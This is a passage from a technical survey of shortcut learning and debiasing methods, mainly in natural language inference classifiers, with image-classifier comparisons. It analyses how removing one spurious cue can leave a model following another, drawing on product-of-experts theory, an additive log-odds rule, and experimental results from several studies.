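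A weak or underconfident bias model subtracts too little. If it gives the indicated label a probability of 70% instead of 90%, it subtracts 0.85 from the log-odds and leaves 1.35. On an example with no other evidence, the main model's target for that label is then 79%, so even a perfectly trained main model keeps part of the shortcut. A bias model that gives 98% subtracts 3.9 and leaves −1.7. The target falls to 16%, and the main model learns to use the shortcut in reverse. Overfitting can cause this overconfidence. Clark and colleagues advise guarding against it because both models train on the same examples, and a bias model that memorises some of them becomes more confident than the shortcut justifies.

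The same subtraction applies to the core feature if the bias model has learned part of it, as the bag-of-words model of He and colleagues did. If a bias model captures half of the core feature's log-odds, the main model learns only the other half. It still learns the full log-odds of shortcuts outside the bias model, so those shortcuts have more influence on the answer. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) extends its debiasing method to address one version of this problem, in which shallow patterns partly solve the task by eliminating obviously wrong answers.

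### When shortcuts are correlated

Without independence, the optimum is still $P(k\mid x)/b_k$, but it no longer separates into one factor per feature. Clark and colleagues constructed such a case by adding artificial tokens to MNLI hypotheses. In 80% of the training examples, the first token indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and a final "0" marked the first token as reliable. In the other 20%, the first token was random and the final token was "1". The bias model received only the first token, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of example.

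Across both kinds, the first token is right 78.7% of the time, and a calibrated bias model always gives the indicated label a probability of 78.7%. A main model that ignored the token would give that label an average probability of 33%. Where the token is reliable, the formula yields a target of 55% without other evidence, so part of the shortcut remains. Where the token is random, the target is 6%, so the main model should learn to avoid the indicated label. In the experiment, the main model gave that label an average probability of 22.5% when the token was random. This is below 33% but not as low as 6%, presumably because the sentences also provided evidence.

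Clark and colleagues' remedy, called learned-mixin, multiplies the bias model's log-probabilities by a factor that the main model learns to set for each example. The factor was near 0 where the token was random and near 1.9 where it was informative, and the average rose from 22.5% to 34.5%. But the main model can also set the factor to zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which sometimes happened. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, but had to tune its strength on the test set because they had no other suitable data.

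Shortcuts in natural NLI data depend on each other in similar ways. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI counterexamples to the lexical-overlap rule, and about half of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. Such a negation is therefore a sign that overlap is less reliable, much as the final token was in the artificial data.

Correlated shortcuts also cause trouble when the product includes several bias models. If two shortcuts always occur together, a bias model for either one is enough to remove both. Two separate bias models subtract the same evidence twice, so the main model learns to treat the pair as evidence against the label it actually predicts. A single bias model trained on both shortcuts would avoid this double counting, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose separate ones so that no bias model would learn relations between the shortcuts.

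### An additive rule for several shortcuts

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives what happens to particular groups of examples when training neutralises some shortcuts and leaves others. It analyses a linear classifier with two labels. Each input has a core feature and several shortcuts, all of which point to one label or the other. Given the correct label, these features are independent of one another. A shortcut is "covered" if the developer edits every training example so that the shortcut points to a random label. The shortcut then no longer helps predict the correct label, so the trained classifier ignores it. This assumes that no edit accidentally changes the correct label, a complication Alavi treats separately.

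A feature that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ has the weight $w = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, its log-odds of being right. A group is the set of examples on which certain shortcuts conflict, the rest are aligned, and the core feature points to the correct label. The classifier labels a group correctly exactly when its score is positive:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{aligned}}} w_j - \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{conflicting}}} w_j.$$

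The rule follows because independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. Alavi proves the same rule for a second setting, in which the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts are always right in training and the classifier separates the two labels by the widest possible margin. In that setting, a feature's weight is the square of its magnitude, so a shortcut with a large magnitude can outweigh a core feature that is never wrong.

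The group with the lowest score is the one where every uncovered shortcut conflicts with the core. Its score is the core's weight minus the weights of those shortcuts. Covering one more shortcut removes one of the subtracted weights and raises the score, so worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst) cannot fall.

Other groups don't have this protection. If the newly covered shortcut was aligned on a group, the group's score drops by that shortcut's weight. The classifier starts to get the group wrong if the score was positive but no larger than that weight. Before the change, the aligned shortcut had incidentally helped outweigh a conflicting one.

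The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature outweighs all the shortcuts left uncovered combined. A developer can therefore leave some weak shortcuts alone, and covering the heaviest ones first takes the fewest edits.

### An example with two shortcuts

Suppose the core feature has weight 1, the first shortcut 4 and the second shortcut 2. The rule gives these scores:

| Shortcuts removed | Neither conflicts | Only the first conflicts | Only the second conflicts | Both conflict |
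|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7 | −1 | +3 | −5 |
| First | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | +5 | −3 | +5 | −3 |
| Both | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Before debiasing, the group where only the first shortcut conflicts scores $1 - 4 + 2 = -1$, and the group where only the second conflicts scores $1 + 4 - 2 = +3$, so the classifier fails a challenge set for the first shortcut and passes one for the second. After the developer removes the first shortcut, the two groups score $1 + 2 = +3$ and $1 - 2 = -1$ respectively, so the classifier passes the first challenge set and fails the second. The lowest score in the table rises from −5 to −1.

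The second shortcut's weight stays at 2 throughout. Before debiasing, the answers always follow the first shortcut, because its weight of 4 is more than the other two weights, 1 and 2, combined. Afterwards, they always follow the second. Judged by its answers, the model has a substituted shortcut, although training did not strengthen it. A developer who tests only the first shortcut would conclude that debiasing had fully succeeded. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises such evaluations in general, because avoiding a known shortcut does not establish that a model uses features relevant to the task.

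In-distribution accuracy does not always show that a model has switched to another shortcut. If the weights are log-odds, the core feature is right 73% of the time, the first shortcut 98% and the second 88%, so removing the first shortcut lowers accuracy from 98% to 88%. In Alavi's second setting, all three features are always right in-distribution, so accuracy stays at 100%.

Product of experts produces the same result. Let $z_c$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ be +1 or −1 depending on which label each feature points to. The log-odds given the whole input are $z_c + 4z_1 + 2z_2$. A calibrated bias model given only the first shortcut has log-odds $4z_1$. Subtracting these leaves $z_c + 2z_2$, the log-odds of the classifier in the second row of the table.

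A badly calibrated bias model changes the pattern. If its log-odds are only $2z_1$, the main model becomes $z_c + 2z_1 + 2z_2$, which scores +1 when only one shortcut conflicts and −3 when both do. It passes both challenge sets while relying on both shortcuts, because on each set the aligned shortcut cancels the conflicting one. If the bias model's log-odds are $9z_1$, the main model becomes $z_c - 5z_1 + 2z_2$, and its lowest score is −6, on examples where the first shortcut is aligned and the second conflicts. The lowest score before debiasing was −5, so the worst-group guarantee does not hold for an overconfident bias model.

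### How closely simulations followed the rule

Alavi fitted logistic regressions to simulated data with three or five shortcuts. With 100,000 training examples, the rule and the fitted classifier disagreed on 0.39% of 7,680 group results, all in cases where the score was close to zero. In another set of simulations, the rule predicted that covering a shortcut would make a group worse in 813 cases, and the group did get worse in 98.4% of them.

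These simulations used a linear classifier, independent features, and edits to every training example, as the rule assumes. When Alavi edited only half of the examples, the covered shortcuts kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. A partly removed shortcut can still hide the effect of another.

### The Whac-A-Mole effect in image classifiers

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) had already documented this kind of exchange in image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto street or countryside backgrounds next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban car types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each independently match the car type 95% of the time,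 so both mismatch in only 0.25% of the images.

Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops from its in-distribution level when the background, the object, or both are uncommon.

| Training | Drop, background uncommon | Drop, object uncommon | Drop, both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
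| GroupDRO with both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

GroupDRO concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss, and it needs shortcut labels to form those groups. When given labels for only one shortcut, it reduced the accuracy drop from that shortcut but more than doubled the drop from the other. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off, to varying degrees, with all four label-based methods they tried.

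They describe it as increased reliance on the other shortcut, but Alavi's rule explains it without any increase. The last column, for images where both cues are uncommon, helps to separate the two explanations. Neither shortcut helps by accident on these images, so removing one should improve accuracy, and it did in all eight runs that used labels for a single shortcut. But CutMix, a general augmentation method that pastes patches of one training image into another, widened the drop for backgrounds to 45.0 points and the drop for both to 86.5. Losing accidental help cannot explain the 86.5-point drop, so CutMix probably did make the network rely more on backgrounds relative to the cars.

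EIIL infers groups from the behaviour of a briefly trained reference model. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), an ordinary network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the validation images and the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were between 71% and 72%. Training the reference model for one extra epoch reversed which shortcut EIIL reduced and which it made worse. The weak learners that NLI researchers use when the shortcuts are unknown carry the same risk, because the shortcuts they capture depend on their size and how long they train.

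Li and colleagues also report the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding one to every test image cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures made the network rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This evidence is weaker than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures, and most of the other increases were below 10% of the original value.

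The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced all three accuracy drops on UrbanCars to between 2.1 and 5.9 points. It trains a separate final layer for each shortcut, using images edited to change that shortcut, so it requires a list of the shortcuts.

### Testing the rule on deep networks

Alavi tested the rule on nonlinear networks by adding four artificial shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 99.2% in-distribution accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. Covering three of the shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to only 6.3% on average, while covering all four raised it to 70.9%, near the maximum of about 73% that the network could reach from the animals alone. The rule predicts this late jump because each shortcut alone outweighed the core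 feature.

Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the 512 combinations of covered shortcuts, newly covered shortcut and group, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average where the newly covered shortcut had been aligned and a still-uncovered one conflicted.

Covering an aligned shortcut lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average in groups with no uncovered conflicting shortcut, mostly when it was the last aligned shortcut left. This contradicted the prediction that these groups would keep their accuracy. The aligned shortcuts had been leading the network to the right answer on some images where it would otherwise misidentify the animal.

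The effect was smaller for a pretrained network on photographs of birds, because a network that recognises the birds well relies less on shortcuts. The shortcuts here were the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8%, depending on which shortcut was covered, and to 98.2% when both were.

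Alavi also rebuilt UrbanCars and repeated part of the comparison. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an early model gets wrong, reduced the drop for backgrounds from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the drop for objects from 10.1 to 16.4. Such trade-offs are common but can be avoided. ShortcutProbe, which needs no shortcut labels, reduced both drops to about 3 points, though it also lowered in-distribution accuracy by about four points.

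The additive picture may fit language less well than it fits these images, in which the experimenters could change each shortcut separately. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, leaves open how shortcuts interact and notes that a single token can carry several of them. For example, adding "not" to a hypothesis introduces a negation cue, can change its overlap with the premise, and usually changes the correct label.

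## Experiments in which reliance moved to another shortcut

Experiments like those on composite images are hard to repeat with ordinary NLI data. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) avoided this problem by building text tasks with two planted shortcuts. They debiased BERT against one shortcut and measured its reliance on both.

### Six tasks with two planted shortcuts

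Every task has two labels and a pair of inputs. Three tasks use sequences of ten numbers, so that knowledge from pretraining helps little. The other three use English sentences and resemble NLI.

| Task | What determines the correct label | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether the first number of sequence 1 is larger than that of sequence 2 | An added "1" or "2" | Which of the last two positions has the same number in both sequences |
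| Sum | Whether the first five numbers of sequence 1 have the larger sum | Same | Same |
| Factorization | Whether either sequence's first five numbers have a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | Same | Same |
| Lexical inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | "like" or "love" instead of "hate" | Whether added openings ("What we think", "What we believe") match |
| Logical inference | Whether an and/or statement follows from a list of people | "running" or "cycling" instead of "walking" | Whether added endings ("once more", "once again") match |
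| Commonsense inference | Which person a pronoun refers to | "Inside" or "Within" instead of "In" | Whether added phrases ("being told", "being narrated") match |

In the lexical task, one pair without shortcuts is "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". Replacing "hate" with "like" signals entailment and replacing it with "love" signals non-entailment, although neither change affects whether the final words are synonyms.

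Ravichander and colleagues supplied the bias probabilities themselves instead of training a bias model. They used the probabilities that a model relying only on the targeted shortcut would give, and 0.5 for examples without that shortcut. These probabilities therefore contained no information about the core feature, which avoids one of the problems that trained bias models cause.

They measured reliance, $R$, as the share of test examples on which the model gives the label that the shortcut points to. In the test data, each shortcut is independent of the correct answer and of the other shortcut, so a model that ignores it scores about 0.5, and a model that always follows it scores 1. With equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, error consistency is $\kappa = 2R - 1$, which equals the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of example. The table below gives averages over five training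 runs. The accuracies are for examples with neither shortcut, where guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Targeted shortcut | 0.986 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
| | Hidden shortcut | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Sum | Targeted shortcut | 0.978 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.590 |
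| | Hidden shortcut | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Factorization | Targeted shortcut | 0.979 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.547 |
| | Hidden shortcut | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | Targeted shortcut | 0.902 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.418 |
| | Hidden shortcut | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
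| | Accuracy (%) | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| Logical inference | Targeted shortcut | 0.847 | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.553 |
| | Hidden shortcut | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Commonsense inference | Targeted shortcut | 0.924 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.683 |
| | Hidden shortcut | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

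On the factorization task, product of experts cut reliance on the targeted shortcut from 0.979 to 0.502, but reliance on the hidden shortcut rose from 0.687 to 0.992. Accuracy without shortcuts stayed at chance, so BERT had not learned the task either before or after debiasing.

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it in only three, although the paper's summary is that debiasing "consistently increases" this reliance. In the other three, the sum, logical and commonsense tasks, it lowered the score for the hidden shortcut. The drop on the logical task, from 0.637 to 0.627, may be noise, since the paper gives no spread across runs. Confidence regularization also left more of the targeted shortcut in place. On the commonsense task, the model still relied on that shortcut, with a score of 0.683, and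 showed no sign of having switched to another.

On the sum task, the usual measurements barely distinguish reweighting from product of experts. Both methods brought reliance on the targeted shortcut to 0.499, and their accuracies differ by less than one point. But the reweighted model scored 0.904 on the hidden shortcut, while the product-of-experts model scored 0.627.

A model can be highly accurate on examples without shortcuts and still follow a shortcut when one is present. The reweighted BERT model for the logical task got 99.7% of the examples without shortcuts right, but its score of 0.904 on the hidden shortcut means that its accuracy was about 81 percentage points higher on aligned examples than on conflicting ones. It therefore got at most 19% of the conflicting examples right.

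These scores don't establish that debiasing strengthened the response to the hidden shortcut. Suppose a third of the test examples lack the targeted shortcut, and a model follows the targeted shortcut where it occurs and the hidden one elsewhere. The model would score 1 on the targeted shortcut and 0.67 on the hidden one, close to BERT's scores on factorization. Removing the targeted shortcut would then raise the hidden score to 1 with no further learning, as the additive rule predicts. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the ordinary model's reliance on the hidden shortcut using only examples without the targeted one.

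Ravichander and colleagues conclude that reliance shifts more on harder tasks. The results on the number tasks fit this conclusion, but the switch was also almost complete on the lexical task, which they count among the simpler ones. BERT's accuracy on that task was 67.6%, which suggests that it had learned the core feature only weakly.

Further experiments varied the amount of training data and the share of wrong labels in the lexical task. With more data, reweighting and product of experts became better at suppressing the targeted shortcut. With more wrong labels, ordinary training and confidence regularization relied more on the targeted shortcut, while the other methods relied more on the hidden shortcut. Reliance on the hidden shortcut increased most with filtering, which deletes every training example that contains the targeted shortcut. This result matters for NLI because real corpora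 have some wrong labels, but the main experiments used only 2,080 to 20,000 training examples per task, compared with 392,702 in MNLI.

Ravichander and colleagues tested DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model than BERT, on only the three English tasks and report that it behaved much like BERT. However, the published graph is weak evidence of substitution because its axis is labeled with the targeted shortcut, while its caption refers to the hidden one.

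### When the targeted shortcut is the only one

A second experiment left out the hidden shortcut. Debiasing again worked by the usual measure, reducing reliance on the targeted shortcut from at least 0.89 to between 0.46 and 0.59. Accuracy on examples without the shortcut changed as follows.

| Task | Ordinary (%) | Reweighting (%) | Product of experts (%) | Confidence regularization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
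| Greater number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Sum | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Factorization | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Two methods helped considerably on the easiest number task, where BERT could learn the core feature. None of the methods taught it factorization or commonsense inference. The small gains on the commonsense task are within sampling error, which is about three points either way for 1,095 test examples. Removing a shortcut does not give a model the ability to do the task, and a model without that ability is likely to use any other cue in the data.

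Ravichander and colleagues take these failures as a sign that complex tasks need new ways of training. The experiment can't establish this, because BERT had only 2,080 examples from which to learn commonsense inference. They also measure difficulty by the number of bits needed to encode the labels as the model learns, but this measure doesn't establish it either. For the English tasks it ranges from 461 to 480 bits, about the same as the 476 bits needed to encode 476 coin flips, one per example. This makes the logical task look unlearnable, yet BERT solves it almost perfectly.

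### Rebalancing thousands of words

Natural datasets contain far more than two shortcuts. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to weaken thousands of them at once by reweighting the training examples. They treated any word that occurs more often with one label as a possible shortcut, since no single word should settle whether a premise entails a hypothesis. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples.

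They looked for non-negative example weights $q_i$, summing to one, that would make every label equally common among the examples containing any given word. For each word $j$ and label $y$, out of $K$ labels, the goal was

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\; j \in x_i,\; y_i = y} q_i}{\sum_{i:\; j \in x_i} q_i} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

The search minimised the squared deviations from this goal over all words that occur at least 100 times. Besides SNLI and MNLI, the team used QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, in which it decides whether two questions are duplicates. Imbalance in the table is the average gap between a label's share among examples with a given word and the share expected if the word were uninformative. The last two columns give the imbalance for 200 randomly chosen bigrams (pairs of adjacent words).

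| Dataset | Words included | Word imbalance before | Word imbalance after | Bigram imbalance before | Bigram imbalance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

The method reduced word imbalance in three datasets but made it worse in MNLI, where it was already low. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model similar to BERT, on the three improved datasets. They used a permutation test to check whether each model was more accurate on examples with the label that their words usually accompany. For SNLI, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was at most $2.2 \times 10^{-23}$ with the original weights and about $10^{-14}$ with the new ones. For QQP, it was still at most $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$.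 QNLI was the only dataset where models trained on the new weights showed no clear sign of lexical shortcuts, and the original evidence there was already weak.

These probabilities measure how strong the evidence is, so we can't tell from them how much reliance fell. Part of the remaining difference may also come from the test examples. "Favorite" usually appears with the neutral label in SNLI, because a photo rarely shows what someone's favourite thing is, and Serrano and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may be of lower quality. Pretraining was not necessary for the effect, since smaller networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data showed even stronger evidence of lexical shortcuts.

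Balancing the labels for individual words can unbalance them for bigrams. For example, to make the three labels equally common among examples containing "nobody", the 13 that aren't labeled contradiction would need two thirds of the total weight. Each would then count about 364 times as much as an average contradiction example with that word, so any bigram in those 13 examples would become strongly associated with their labels.

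In SNLI, bigram imbalance more than doubled. Serrano and colleagues propose that the models recovered the word shortcuts through such bigrams. This is plausible, but they measured the bigrams only in the training data and did not test whether the models relied on them more after reweighting. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that shortcuts remained, but only indirect evidence that reliance moved to other shortcuts.

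### Low overlap as a shortcut

Debiasing may miss part of even a single named shortcut. High word overlap suggests entailment, and low overlap may suggest non-entailment. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) examined the link between low overlap and non-entailment, which they call the reverse bias. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then tested them on all of SNLI, with examples grouped by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

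| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailment (%) | BERT, non-entailment (%) | RoBERTa, entailment (%) | RoBERTa, non-entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
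| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The overlap shortcut is strong only when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which is the only case HANS tests. The reverse pattern is weaker but covers a much wider range of overlap levels.

Rajaee and colleagues then tried three debiasing methods: training for 20 passes over the data instead of three, extra training on examples that a simple model either never learned or learned and then forgot, and product of experts with TinyBERT as the weak learner. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on the conflicting half of HANS from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it by 27 points on the aligned half and by four on MNLI. None of the three methods changed performance much on pairs with little or no overlap, where entailments remained much harder than non-entailments. The reverse shortcut had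 not grown, so this is a case of incomplete coverage, in which debiasing improves the HANS score but leaves a closely related shortcut unchanged.

Difficulty may account for part of the gap. One low-overlap entailment describes poker players at a table as people "gathered around a flat surface to play a card game", so a model has to know several synonyms to recognise the entailment. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI's rarer combinations of overlap and label include noisy examples. Either a shortcut or a weak vocabulary could explain the accuracies they report.

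A further experiment suggests that debiasing does not work only by showing the model more counterexamples. The second method's extra training set contained 782 non-entailments with full overlap, the same kind of example as the conflicting half of HANS. BERT scored 55.9% on that half with these examples and still scored 50.3% without them. Most of the improvement must have come from other examples, so it is hard to predict from the extra training set which shortcuts the method will affect.

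### Methods aimed at one shortcut and tested on others

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison on natural NLI data in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They debiased BERT separately against word overlap, cues in the hypothesis, and sentence length, then tested each resulting model on challenge sets for all three shortcuts and on several other sets. RW stands for reweighting and PoE for product of experts.

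| Test (accuracy, %) | Ordinary | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis, RW | Hypothesis, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| MNLI examples with misleading surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
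| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Pairs with misleading words | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| MNLI, standard test | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

Debiasing against overlap raised the HANS score by five to seven points but lowered accuracy on misleading surface patterns by more than three. Debiasing against length lowered the HANS score by four to seven points. Some methods also improved accuracy on tests they did not target. For example, hypothesis debiasing with product of experts raised accuracy on pairs with misleading words by 3.5 points but did not improve the HANS score.

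Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The set of misleading surface patterns has only about 370 examples, which gives a sampling error of more than four points either way. The HANS losses after length debiasing are more convincing because HANS has 30,000 examples, but those models also lost about three points on MNLI, so part of the HANS loss may reflect a general drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, so it's unclear whether the models had become more inclined to answer "entailment" when the words overlap.

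Targeting all three shortcuts together did not solve the problem. Multiplying the three sets of example weights lowered the HANS score to 54.6%, and putting all three bias models into one product gave 61.5%, both worse than ordinary training. The product may have counted related shortcuts twice, which is possible in theory. Combining the predictions of three separately reweighted models worked better, with 72.5% on HANS and 83.1% on length mismatch, but left accuracy on misleading surface patterns unchanged at 73.9%.

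### Changes that reduced more than one shortcut

Reliance does not always move to another shortcut. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, weakened two shortcuts with one method. They trained a bag-of-words model alongside the main one and removed from the combined output whatever the bag-of-words model could produce alone. On balanced MNLI examples, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.3% where contradiction words mislead and from 59.4% to 69.3% where word overlap misleads. Ordinary MNLI accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

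A bag-of-words model that sees both sentences can learn both cues, so in effect this method targeted both. The result agrees with the theory that debiasing removes whatever the bias model has learned. An alternative that removed label information from the individual word representations was less successful. Its best version raised accuracy on examples with misleading contradiction words from 45.3% to 49.5% but lowered it on examples with misleading overlap from 58.5% to 56.2%. Zhou and Bansal explain that a classifier can still compare the words of the two sentences even if no single word favours a label. Both experiments used networks without pretraining that scored about 70% on MNLI, well below BERT.

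Broader training data also helped. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on four NLI datasets with a combined 1.35 million examples, instead of on MNLI alone. Its HANS score rose from 72.0% to 77.0%, and none of the other six challenge scores fell. The added data included examples people had written to fool NLI models. This training didn't target a particular shortcut, and its benefits may come partly from better learning of the core feature.

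Rajaee and colleagues also found that product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on WANLI from 56.9% to 71.6%. Crowd workers and a language model produced WANLI together, and it contains fewer known shortcuts than MNLI. A model can therefore improve on varied new examples and still have trouble with low-overlap entailments.

The method in *MiMu* makes a model spread its attention over more of the input without specifying which shortcuts to avoid. It raised BERT's HANS score from 61.5% to 70.7%. Accuracy on reworded question pairs that are not duplicates rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on true duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%. Both test sets target word overlap, so they are less informative about whether reliance moved to another shortcut.

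### Similar effects in newer language models

The NLI experiments above mostly used BERT and RoBERTa, released in 2018 and 2019. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report similar side effects in newer language models, though on other tasks.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four methods for reducing social stereotypes on ten models. They targeted race, religion, gender or profession, then measured the model's preference for stereotypical sentences in all four categories. Reducing one kind of stereotype often increased another or made the model less coherent. The evidence for religion is limited because only 78 test items covered it. Three of the methods change the prompt or a trained model's activations, and the fourth edits its weights, so the mechanism may differ from how a classifier learns shortcuts from its training data.

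A closer parallel comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and tend to favour long ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Some of the lost accuracy may come directly from having less room to answer, but the rise in confidence looks like substitution, with confidence replacing length as the shortcut. Agreement with the user, a third suspected shortcut, did not change significantly.

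Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish successful debiasing from substitution, even when the true quality of every answer is known. The proof depends on a language model producing answers that differ from those in the test set after it is trained on the altered reward. It does not apply directly to an NLI classifier, which labels sentence pairs it is given. If a fixed test set includes examples on which the second shortcut is wrong, it can expose substitution in such a classifier, as the six planted-shortcut tasks did.

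## Listing the shortcuts a debiased model might use

Someone has to think of a substituted shortcut before they can build a test set that exposes it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers often find such flaws "by chance or intuition". An audit of a debiased classifier needs to start more systematically, with a list of candidate shortcuts that goes well beyond the one the debiasing targeted.

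Some methods search the training data for features that correlate with a label. Others search for inputs that change the trained model's answers. A language model can also propose candidate shortcuts, as in *UNMASK*. Every candidate remains tentative until someone measures how much the model relies on it.

### Counting words

The simplest search counts how often each word occurs with each label. Early studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a label's share among the examples containing word $x$ with its share in the whole dataset:

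$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \ln\frac{\hat p(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y)}.$$

A word that occurs only once gets the highest possible value, so these rankings need a minimum count. Poliak and colleagues reported only words that occurred at least five times.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replace the arbitrary minimum with a significance test. If a word were uninformative, each of the three NLI labels would have a share of about $p_0 = 1/3$ among its $n$ occurrences. The z-statistic is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds that:

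$$z = \frac{\hat p(y\mid x) - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

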